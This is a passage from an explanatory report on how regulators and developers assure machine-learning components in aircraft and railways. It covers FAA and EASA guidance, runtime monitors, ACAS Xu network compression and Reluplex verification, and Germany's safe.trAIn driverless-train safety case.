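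When the rules do not cover a question about a project, the FAA and the applicant work out an answer in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. An issue paper gives a developer a definite answer for a real product, which EASA's early guidance could not. But an answer about altitude suggestions is of fairly little use to the maker of a runway camera. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

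### Evidence about the process or about the model?

In slides from March 2024, NASA (2024) asked what evidence would be enough to show that a machine-learning component meets its requirements. The FAA leans towards a different answer from the one favoured in the draft standard.

The FAA's worry about the draft's focus on process is easy to illustrate. A team could keep immaculate records of its data, training runs and reviews and still produce a runway detector that does badly on wet concrete. The agency has therefore described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. For the runway camera, they would come to something like this:

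- *Precision*: how closely its estimates match the known positions in the data.
- *Behaviour*: what it does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside.
- *Expected error*: how far off its estimates are likely to be in use, as a statistical measure.
- *Confidence*: how good each estimate is, expressed as a number.
- *Sensitivity*: how much the estimate moves when the image changes slightly.
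- *Data completeness*: whether the data cover all the inputs the camera should be able to handle.

The applicant would then show that the deployed system, as opposed to the version on the developer's computers, meets each requirement.

The case for process evidence is that flawed data produces flawed measurements. If nobody photographed wet runways, the test set has none either, and the detector can still score well. Finding the gap requires examining how the team chose its images. The FAA accepts this point, since its own list includes data completeness. The committee also describes the draft as performance-based and treats safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about emphasis, and a developer aiming at level C could probably satisfy both, at some expense.

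Neither kind of evidence goes much further than that, and the number of flight hours required suggests why. Aviation customarily allows failures with major effects (level C) up to once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones (level B) once in 10 million, and catastrophic ones (level A) once in a billion. Regulators do not apply these figures to software errors, but they indicate roughly what failure rates measurement would have to demonstrate. Under the 3/*r* rule, demonstrating the level C rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years for level B and 10,000 for level A.

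Reviewers cannot close that gap by reading the design, as they do with conventional software, so at levels A and B the FAA's measurements fall short where the process evidence is weakest. EASA gives more general reasons for excluding those levels, namely that aviation has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted techniques for assuring it. The agency says it will revisit the limit as techniques improve. Until then, a developer can't avoid it by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because EASA applies the full rigour of whatever level the network's own role requires.

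### The cost of doing it twice

Manufacturers sell aircraft worldwide, so they could have to produce separate evidence for the same product if regulators' expectations differ. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process the extra cost "would likely preclude the use of ML technologies" in aircraft. They offer no figures for this forecast, and they have an interest in the matter because they work for companies that would pay the cost. The forecast is still plausible for a modest product, such as a pilot's aid at level D, because a second round of approval could cancel most of the benefit. They want each regulator to accept the other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement, and they propose joint pilot projects to build trust. In June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA,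 EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*), but this falls well short of accepting each other's approvals.

Europe's first approvals also appear to be late. Several manufacturers and suppliers had applications in progress under EASA's early guidance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There seems to be no public report of one. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists concept papers, research and proposed rules among the agency's recent work, but no approved product. An approval may have gone through without publicity, and if the applications did slip, the products could be the cause as easily as the method.

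EASA noted in its 2024 concept paper that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which engineers write down the facts and rules that the system reasons from. It did not name the applicants or say how many there were.

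## What did aircraft developers build instead?

EASA's applicants are anonymous, but a few companies have disclosed enough to compare what they planned with what they built. Honeywell Aerospace, which makes cockpit electronics, says its thinking has shifted from "what's possible?" to "what's certifiable?", but it does not name anything it dropped as a result. Other companies give more detail, although it is usually harder to establish why they changed their plans than what they changed.

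### A network that suggests an altitude

The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel changes during the flight. Conventional software can calculate it, but doing so takes a lot of computation. The Collins Aerospace network for which the FAA agreed an issue paper suggests an altitude instead, in a function called Recommended Cruise Level. The function is assigned level D because the pilot can ignore its suggestions.

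Collins chose the function because so little was at stake. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports a conference panel at which Kyle Ford of Collins explained that the function offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The company worked on it with the FAA for more than a year. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

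- *Design and use*: the structure of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain.
- *Training*: where the data came from, how the developers selected them, and which tools and settings they used to train the network.
- *Performance*: test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and those of the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in the issue paper. Like EASA, the FAA made no allowance for the network being only one component of a larger program.

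This was a much easier case than a runway camera. A conventional algorithm already existed for the same job, so engineers could in principle compute the right answer for any test input, whereas somebody has to establish the right answer for each camera image. The hardest question, which Cofer (2023) raised in slides for Collins, is how developers can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. That question also mattered less here. At level D, developers can leave part of it open because a strange suggestion wastes some fuel or a moment of the pilot's attention.

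The issue paper approves a way of showing compliance, which does not mean that a network is in airline service. The case is also only weak evidence that assurance problems restricted the design, because Collins set out to build something minor and there is no sign that it scaled back a more ambitious plan. It does show how modest a function the company thought it needed for a first attempt.

### Flying without learned components

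Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft, so that a pilot on the ground can supervise the whole flight. In late 2023 it flew one with nobody on board. The company's chief executive has said that its aircraft use no AI. Engineers wrote the rules that control the aircraft, so they can still trace requirements to code and tests in the usual way.

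That statement shows what the company built, but not why. Automatic flight between known runways doesn't necessarily require a machine that recognises things. Autopilots have followed written rules for decades, and an engineer might well choose the same approach even if certification were easy.

The company avoided learned components, but its target dates for FAA approval have still slipped. An aircraft without a pilot on board raises many other questions, such as what it should do when the radio link fails or another aircraft gets in its way. A similar delay to a project that does use learned components therefore can't all be due to machine learning.

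Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, combines machine learning with conventional methods. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the panel covered by Evans that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand said machine learning performs better where the aircraft has to recognise what it sees, so Joby's choice reflects performance as well as the need for approval. Joby also surrounds the learned functions with conventional hardware and software that detect a fault, alert the pilot and put the aircraft into a safe mode.

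### What a runtime monitor can catch

These surrounding layers act as runtime monitors, and engineers can keep them simple enough to check with the usual methods. In NASA guidance written to inform the FAA and the wider industry, Brat and Pai make separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup that takes over, and the architecture that connects them.

Two researchers at NASA's Ames centre, He and Schumann, combine a monitor with a camera-based network that guides an uncrewed aircraft down the middle of a runway. A simple version of such a system might work like this:

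1. The network estimates from the camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the control software steers to correct the error.
2. The monitor gets the aircraft's position from a separate source, such as satellite navigation, and compares it with a limit.
3. If the aircraft passes the limit, a switch disconnects the network and hands control to the backup, which brakes in a straight line.
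4. The system alerts the operator and keeps the network disconnected until the aircraft has stopped.

The limit has to leave the backup enough room to stop the aircraft drifting off the runway. Suppose the wheels leave the runway 15 metres from the centreline, the aircraft could be drifting sideways at 2 metres a second, and the backup needs 3 seconds to stop the drift. The aircraft could move another 6 metres in that time. If the position measurement could also be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to act at 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 metres from the centreline. A wider safety margin would cause more needless takeovers, and heavy braking during a take-off run is itself dangerous.

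With this arrangement, engineers can put the strictest requirements on the monitor, the switch and the backup, none of which needs to use machine learning. They have to show that the backup will stop the aircraft before the network's mistakes can take it off the runway, but they don't have to show that the network is always right.

The monitor in the runway example works because a second instrument, satellite navigation, can measure the aircraft's position. Satellite navigation would not help if the network's job were to spot a vehicle on the runway, because the aircraft could stay on the centreline and within every limit until it hit the vehicle. A monitor could catch the network's miss only by detecting the vehicle some other way, such as by radar, and the developer would then have two imperfect detectors that may fail together. A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone thought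 to write down.

The backup can also be the weak point. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one about to land in fog needs enough height, fuel and engine power to climb away. In a project on certifying machine learning, the industry research group AVSI asked more generally whether "simplex" monitoring, in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one, could work for very complex applications, and under what conditions it could not.

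*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report published by the FAA in June 2026, assesses runtime assurance together with contingency management, which is planning for what the aircraft does after something fails. The report does not treat monitors as a complete answer, and it recommends new AI-specific standards and more research, including on real-time monitoring.

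In another FAA-published study, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to a hypothetical AI system that performs a level A function, lining an aircraft up with the runway. The approach replaces a fixed list of objectives with three claims that developers argue for: the specified behaviour is the right one, the system implements it correctly, and anything extra in the system is harmless. The last claim is hard to argue for a neural network because nobody can identify which part is extra. The study is research into how to make the argument, not an approval.

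### A table that engineers can check

A simple monitor is poorly suited to a collision-avoidance system, because checking the system's advice requires knowing the right advice. The ACAS X family of systems stores that knowledge in a very large table.

Airliners today carry TCAS II, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is its planned successor. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, also gives vertical advice, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well. Engineers wrote the decision rules for TCAS II by hand. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a set of FAA slides, explains that ACAS X replaces those rules with optimised logic.

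To produce this logic, engineers divide all possible encounters into a grid of situations. For ACAS Xu's horizontal advice, each situation combines seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advice. A computer then scores every piece of advice in every situation by working backwards from how encounters end:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

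Here *Q* is the score for giving advice *a* in situation *s*. *R* is the immediate reward, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for a needless alert. *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and the last term is the score of the best advice in that situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advice with the highest score.

The calculation uses no training examples. Engineers write a model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and the computer finds the best policy for that model. The model may be wrong, but the resulting table is finite and fixed, and a reviewer can look up any entry.

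The ACAS Xu table is very large. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version that engineers had already shrunk by a factor of 180. It still held 600 million scores, one for each of five pieces of advice in 120 million situations, and took up more than 2 gigabytes. The researchers wanted something below about 120 megabytes that would run on older avionics, because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. The cost of certifying hardware was therefore one reason to try a neural network.

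They trained a network to reproduce the scores. Ordinary training made the scores accurate on average but often changed which advice ranked first, because the best two scores were frequently close. The network matched the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time. When they put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking, the match rose to 90–94%. The network needed about a thousandth of the table's storage, and in millions of simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

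### What Reluplex proved

Simulations could not show how the network behaved in situations they did not cover. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of a later prototype, which split the job among 45 networks. Each network had 300 internal units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

If engineers knew which units were passing numbers on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex method could search for an input that breaks a given rule. But 300 units, each either passing numbers on or not, allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm postpones choosing among them. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be wrong for its input, corrects such units one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same unit keeps needing correction. Settling about a tenth of the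 units this way was often enough to settle the rest. If the search ends without finding a violation, the rule holds for every input in the chosen range, including those between the grid points.

The researchers tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
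| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Proved for 4, false for 1, no answer for 1 |

The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were only tending to repeat their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the table. After advising a weak left turn, with plenty of vertical separation, the network should have either continued that advice or declared the conflict over, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The researchers planned to retrain the network, and would presumably then have had to repeat the proofs for it.

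These were impressive results for 2017, but Katz and colleagues needed four and a half days of computing for the first row alone. They also used approximate arithmetic, which kept rounding errors small but did not guarantee a correct answer. More importantly, checking ten properties falls far short of showing that the networks give the right advice in every situation.

A point-by-point comparison suggests that the networks don't reliably reproduce the table's advice. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked five of the 45 networks. These agreed with the table 92–99% of the time where its advice was "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of the time where its advice was to turn. Most situations need no action, so an overall average would hide the low agreement on turns. The 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported appears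 to come from a single network covering all the situations, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

A network can disagree with the table without causing a collision. For example, advising a strong left turn where the table advises a weak one counts as wrong but may be just as safe. However, the developer has to defend each kind of disagreement unless the network reproduces the table exactly, in which case the developer can rely on the work already done to justify the table.

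### Keeping the answers exact

Researchers have since looked for ways to save memory without changing the answers. One design, called a safety net, keeps the network but checks it against the table and stores every entry the network gets wrong. In flight, the system checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation isn't among them. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such systems for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical logic. Their networks got at least 97% of the entries right. Including the stored exceptions, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than its table, and the vertical system was more than ten times smaller than its own.

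The study's check covers every point on the grid but not the spaces between them. That is enough if the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before consulting the network. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study, so the savings may not carry over.

Boniol and colleagues do without the network. They turn the table into a chain of yes-or-no questions about the situation and merge branches that lead to the same answers. Many branches can be merged because large neighbouring regions of the table share the same advice. The result reproduces the table's advice exactly, and engineers can check whether safety rules hold across all of it.

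A drawback of this version is that it stores only the winning advice and discards the scores. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible situations when its sensors are uncertain, and also uses them to combine advice about more than one intruder. A system without scores would need another way to do both.

### Which version is certified?

There seems to be no certified neural version of ACAS Xa or ACAS Xu. Boniol and colleagues identify the lookup tables as the certified decision logic. The Reluplex researchers described the networks they studied as "an early prototype", and Christensen and colleagues worked with open-source systems inspired by early prototypes. Online accounts sometimes describe ACAS Xu as a certified neural network, or as one that Reluplex proved safe, but the papers don't support either description.

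Even the tables can be called "certified" only with some qualification. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but according to Maggard, the agency had received no applications and granted no approvals under it by September 2023. ACAS Xu was one of several variants still in development. Manufacturers had little reason to hurry because TCAS II still satisfied US operating rules and European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa, so this was another delay unrelated to neural networks.

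The required software level would have been a further obstacle to a neural version. The FAA classes missing or incorrect advice from ACAS Xa as hazardous and requires level B software for the parts that could cause it without warning. It tolerates a somewhat higher failure rate than usual because pilots can look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart, but it does not lower the software level. Level B is above what the draft standard for machine learning covers and what EASA currently accepts. The developers of ACAS Xu had the table first, and the network was proposed as a way to make it smaller, so this is not a case of developers giving up on a network.

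### From pilots' aid to weapons

Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on the W-shaped process, initially aimed for more than any of its products has achieved so far. EASA described it as working with aircraft makers to specify, build, test and certify "fully autonomous autopilot systems" (Avionics News, 2023). Daedalean also flight-tested a neural network for landing guidance with the FAA (Aviation Week, *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*).

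The company took PilotEye to the regulators, a product it developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to look for other aircraft and hazards such as birds, and points them out to the pilot of a small aircraft. This is a much smaller role than that of an autonomous autopilot. PilotEye may have been a first step towards the autopilot rather than a substitute for it, and a young company has commercial reasons to begin with something it can sell soon.

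According to Daedalean's own timeline, in April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued its equivalent, a certification review item, but approval of a specific application was still to come. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the company expected PilotEye to be certified by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. There appears to be no public record that it was. Public sources also don't show whether the regulators lacked a method, the product needed more work, or the companies lost interest.

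In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean. Destinus plans to use the company's AI in interceptors and cruise missiles, where cameras that find aircraft and recognise terrain would be useful. EASA and the FAA do not certify missiles, so the lack of an approval method for level A and B functions does not prevent this use.

The certification process may have driven Daedalean out of civil aviation. The order of events fits, and a company waiting for its first approval may be more willing to sell. But demand for military drones in Europe was rising sharply over the same period, and could have made the offer attractive even if PilotEye had received its certificate on time. The sale is evidence that the technology changed customers, but without a statement from the people who made the decision, it is not evidence that assurance problems were the cause.

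## Why do driverless trains run on closed metros but rarely on open railways?

A railway can keep people and objects out of a train's path, an option that aircraft developers lack. Metros have done this for decades, so their trains can run without a driver or a machine that recognises what is ahead. On an open railway, people walk onto the track and trees fall across it, so a person or a machine has to watch for them. Neural networks are an obvious candidate for this task, but the European rail software standard advises against them for any safety function. A German project tried to build a convincing safety case for one, but ended in March 2025 without completing it.

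### Who watches the track

Rail engineers describe automation in five grades, from GoA 0 to GoA 4. The table uses the definitions in *Safe.trAIn*, an account by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches for obstacles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight, with no automation | Driver | Street trams |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic systems that can apply the brakes | Driver | Most main-line trains |
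| GoA 2 | Train runs itself between stops; driver starts it and works the doors | Driver | Thameslink, through central London |
| GoA 3 | Train; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | Nobody at the front | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | Train, with no driving staff on board | Nobody at the front | Driverless underground lines in Nuremberg |

The hard step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3. Conventional signalling already keeps trains apart and controls their speed, so a GoA 2 driver mostly watches for things the signalling cannot detect. A metro can largely do without that lookout because it runs in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, often with doors along the platform edge. Engineers can assure these physical protections by ordinary methods. According to *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025), an article in a German rail journal,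 more than 80 metro lines in 48 cities run at GoA 4.

The same article names only one driverless main-line operator, the mining company Rio Tinto. Its AutoHaul system moves iron ore across the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, under the supervision of controllers in Perth. Although the line is not sealed off like a metro, few people live near it, the trains carry no passengers, and the company controls both the trains and the track. A collision is therefore less likely than on a regional railway and would probably hurt fewer people. AutoHaul made its first driverless delivery in 2018, about three years after Rio Tinto had originally hoped to finish the system. It runs on automatic train control linked to standard European signalling, so the delay is not evidence of a problem with assuring learned perception.

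A regional railway has level crossings, open platforms and long stretches of unfenced track. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) knew of no obstacle detection system that fully takes over the driver's job of keeping watch there.

### What "not recommended" means

The older standards barely covered the use of AI. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. EN 50128, the railway software standard derived from it, extended that advice to SIL 1. Both entries concern software that uses AI to work around faults while it runs, which is quite different from using a neural network to detect people on the track.

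EN 50716 is broader than EN 50128, which it replaced in 2023. Its Table A.3 lists "artificial intelligence and machine learning" (technique 13) as "NR" (not recommended) at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It makes no recommendation either way for basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. According to an annex, the technique is not recommended because there is still no generally accepted way to verify machine learning, despite a lot of research.

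A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but Röhrig explains that this takes a justification specific to the application, which an assessor can follow. Justifying a departure from one table entry would not be enough, because a learned system also fails to meet many of the standard's requirements for activities and documents. No ready-made set of measures exists for any SIL. The developer could borrow measures from other sources, such as the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800, but would have to show separately that they are effective enough for the SIL in question.

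Under EU Regulation 402/2013, on how railways assess risk, an applicant can justify a risk in three ways: by following recognised rules, by comparison with a similar system already accepted as safe enough, or by explicitly estimating the risk. An "NR" (not recommended) rating in the software standard makes the first way very difficult for a learned component, but the applicant can still use the other two.

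In practice, the standards still discourage the use of machine learning. Siemens Mobility and its partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents for help with a learned obstacle detector. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), the company's final report on the German project, says there was too little experience with most of them to support clear advice for a particular safety integrity level (SIL). Röhrig had the impression that EN 50716 had strengthened the industry's reservations about machine learning.

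A 2026 draft amendment would clarify the rule without relaxing it. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, describes the changes as broadly editorial. The amendment would explain that Table A.3 mainly covers the design of safety-related software and does not strictly apply to support tools, and would give examples of AI in work that is not safety-critical. The drafters argue that standards for verifying machine learning are still too immature for less restrictive provisions.

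### The French authority's conditions

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2023 position paper from France's railway safety authority, EPSF, sets out four conditions for authorising a vehicle or fixed installation that uses machine learning. EPSF would authorise only the whole vehicle or installation, never a learned component by itself. The paper is not binding, and EPSF acknowledges that it has no expertise in machine learning.

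The first is that the developer can demonstrate how accurate each output is within a stated scope of use. EPSF illustrates this with a camera system that reports a clear track, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train carries on if the track is clear, speeds up for smoke to avoid stopping beside a fire, and brakes for everything else. Mistaking a person for a tree does no harm, because the train brakes either way. The safety case therefore depends on how often the system is wrong when it reports "clear" or "smoke", which an overall accuracy score would not show.

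The second condition is monitoring to ensure that the system stays accurate as cameras age and railways install new kinds of signal. The third is that investigators can replay an incident. For now, EPSF interprets this as requiring the model to be frozen before it enters service and its inputs to be stored on a robust recorder. Finally, people who investigate incidents or act on the system's advice must have the skills and tools to judge individual outputs critically.

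These conditions are more useful to a developer than "NR", but they leave the hardest parts unanswered. EPSF lists open questions under each condition, including how many tests are enough and how to show that the training images represent the real railway. It also covers only models that supply information to conventional decision software or to a person, and leaves for later those that make the safety decision themselves.

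### How "as good as a driver" became 1%

The German project, safe.trAIn, ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led 16 partners, including universities, the standards body DIN and the inspection companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD. The project aimed to work out how to make the safety case for a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles. The partners concentrated on detecting people on the track and objects heavy enough to endanger passengers, and did not plan to finish a product or a complete safety case.

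The safety target follows the regulation's second route by comparing the system with a human driver. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a set of slides for Siemens, gives the goal as "overall as good as driver". This was hard to turn into testable requirements because the rules for drivers rely on common sense. A driver must look out for "irregularities", but engineers have to specify what size of object the system must detect, at what distance and in what light.

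The project also needed a numerical limit on failures. The partners found that a regional train meets a hazardous obstacle less than once a year, so they chose to measure failures per encounter instead of per hour. This measure is called the probability of failure on demand (PFD), where a "demand" is an occasion on which the safety function has to work. Safety experts used event trees, which trace how an obstacle could lead to an accident, and arrived at a limit of 1%. Meller and colleagues also cite Hinzen's 1993 dissertation on human error in railways, which puts a driver's error probability at 1%.

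For an obstacle detector, a demand occurs when there is an obstacle, and a failure is a miss. If TP is the number of obstacles detected and FN the number missed, then

PFD = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is one minus recall. A detector that finds 197 obstacles out of 200 has a recall of 98.5% and a PFD of 1.5%, so it does not meet the target. Safety engineers specify the PFD, and machine-learning engineers can calculate it from the recall they already measure. Under the 3/*r* rule, demonstrating a PFD of 1% takes about 300 encounters without a miss.

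A target of missing 1% of obstacles is lenient by railway standards. If a train runs for 5,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time, it would miss one every 500,000 hours, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Europe's harmonised design targets are 10⁻⁷ per hour for failures that could directly cause a critical accident and 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic ones. The regulation that sets them permits a less strict target if the applicant can show that it maintains the country's existing level of safety, so the comparison with a human driver matters a great deal. Meller and colleagues equate 1% with SIL 2, but in IEC 61508 it is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

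The comparison depends on the figure for the driver, a single percentage from 1993 that doesn't show how much a driver's performance varies with darkness, distance and fatigue. A separate German project, ATO-Sense, used simulators to measure how reliably and quickly people notice obstacles, which seems a better basis for comparison.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A detector that constantly triggered the brakes would have perfect recall, but the train couldn't run. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 2% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent. If either one can trigger the brakes, the pair misses 0.25% of obstacles but raises a false alarm in almost 4% of clear scenes. If the train brakes only when both detect an obstacle, false alarms fall to 0.04%, but the pair misses almost 10% of obstacles. The project's design combined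 the two rules to balance safety against punctuality. As with the duplicated detectors discussed earlier, real errors would probably not be independent.

### The five pillars

The partners based their safety case on five kinds of evidence, which they called pillars:

- *Processes*: The partners listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and unreliability in rare situations. For each one that applied, developers had to set a checkable requirement and collect evidence at the right stage of development.
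- *Unconventional redundancy*: Instead of duplicating one detector, the design combined different sensors and different kinds of algorithm, so that a weakness in one might not affect the others.
- *Understanding of causes*: Experts checked whether the system gave the right answer for the right reason, for example by using heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced it.
- *Testing*: Tests used synthetic images as well as recordings from a railway site in Berlin, where a test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars.
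- *Monitoring in operation*: A runtime monitor looked for objects outside the set that the system was designed to handle. In one demonstration it picked out a shopping trolley.

The pillars were supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses, but the third shows that this was far from a routine calculation. One test examined whether a network's representation of "obstacle" drew on the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". The two concepts had identical scores, which Zeller interprets as the network responding to a context they share. This is useful to know because a network that responds mainly to the surroundings might miss a person in an unfamiliar setting. But Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores or deciding what score is good enough.

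Some of the redundancy was only planned. Zeller's diagram of the architecture includes a conventional detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, alongside learned detectors for people and large objects. But the prototype that Meller and colleagues describe has learned detectors for the track, people and large obstacles, plus software to merge their results. Röhrig reports that the project considered dissimilar paths but did not concretely implement them.

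One of the learned detectors was designed to be easier to explain. It was a radial basis function network with only three layers, which compares an input with stored reference patterns. The others were larger, and the one for big obstacles was built on foundation models, which are networks already trained on very broad data.

### What the assessors concluded

The three TÜV companies reviewed the concept of the safety case as an exercise, since nobody had applied for approval. The companies found the approach plausible and easy to follow, according to Meller and colleagues, with reservations because the system was a prototype. Meller and colleagues describe the result as laying the foundation for approving a driverless regional train with learned perception.

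The assessors were more critical in their own reports. Röhrig writes that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use and that the safety case was not yet convincing in many respects. TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system fell short of the required 600-metre detection range. Trains need that much warning because steel wheels grip poorly. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared from 100 kilometres an hour needs about 550 metres to stop, roughly ten times the distance a car needs when braking hard.

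Röhrig identifies several weaknesses in the argument. The partners had not properly justified some of their thresholds, the reading of heat maps depended on who interpreted them, and the tests were too few and possibly unrepresentative. It was also unclear whether combining the detectors improved the whole system. Nobody had checked the software tools used for training, although a fault in one could pass unnoticed into the network. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, acknowledge that the project could not show it had dealt with four of its own safety concerns: the gap between synthetic and real images, rare situations, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time.

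The project had to add a section, nicknamed "section 2½", to the standard safety report to cover dangerous errors that testers have found but developers cannot fix. Conventional software seldom has this problem. Developers often cannot fix an error in a neural network because retraining the network to remove it may introduce others.

Both assessors still considered the basic method promising if developers applied it more thoroughly. But Röhrig doubts that it can become a standard soon, because the argument was closely tailored to one application. The next developer would have to build a new case. Another assessor might judge that case differently, because assessing a learned system depends less on checking compliance with rules and more on expert judgement.

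The project shows that even a better detector would lack an accepted route to approval. It does not show that missing assurance alone keeps driverless trains off regional lines, because a railway could have rejected this prototype for its short range, however good the assessment method. A shortage of test data also delayed both the technology and the evidence, and contributed to a three-month extension.

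### What railways are building instead

Siemens Mobility is also working on AutomatedTrain, which has a smaller task. Regional and suburban trains drive themselves between sidings and the stations where they enter or leave service, with test routes in Stuttgart. Siemens and Bosch are each developing an obstacle detection system for it. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, lists 26 sensors for the project, including lidars, radars and infrared cameras, and requires the system to perform at least as well as a driver. According to Meller and colleagues, obstacle detection in AutomatedTrain uses no AI.

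This seems to conflict with Zeller's assumption that only machine learning can detect obstacles on an open railway. Speed may be part of the explanation. At 25 kilometres an hour, the train in the earlier braking example would stop in about 35 metres. Over that distance, a lidar can detect anything sticking up between the rails, and the train can brake without identifying it. The train may stop for a harmless bush, but a false alarm matters less on the way to a siding than on a busy line.

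ARTE, another German project, is testing whether GoA 3 is feasible on a line in Lower Saxony, and it too favours deterministic technology over AI for safety functions. Developers on both projects chose conventional methods while the question of how to approve learned ones was still open, and possibly after they had faced it themselves. The AutomatedTrain and safe.trAIn teams discussed whether AI could be approved. Assurance therefore probably influenced the designs, but neither AutomatedTrain nor ARTE appears to have dropped an earlier plan to use a neural network, so this is not clear evidence of redirection.

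Siemens Mobility is also using what it learned from safe.trAIn in research on remote driving, where a person watches the track through cameras from a control centre. This keeps a human responsible for recognising obstacles, though it doesn't remove the need for a driver. Labour shortages and the cost of signalling affect these choices too.

Learned systems are easier to adopt for inspection and maintenance. Since 2023, Norfolk Southern, an American freight railway, has been installing trackside portals that photograph passing wagons, and learned models pick out possible defects for staff to check. EPSF gives the example of a system that looks for cracks forming in rails and suggests preventive repairs. A false alarm takes up some of an inspector's time, and staff can check the result with other tools before acting on it.

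EPSF points out that this advisory role has a weakness, because the person who reviews the system's warnings can't question one that it never gives. A crack that the system misses is no more dangerous than before if the railway keeps its existing inspections. But if the railway uses the system to justify fewer manual inspections, safety starts to depend on how many cracks the system misses, and the railway needs the same kind of evidence as the developers of a driverless train.

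## How did medical AI win approval, and which kinds went around it?

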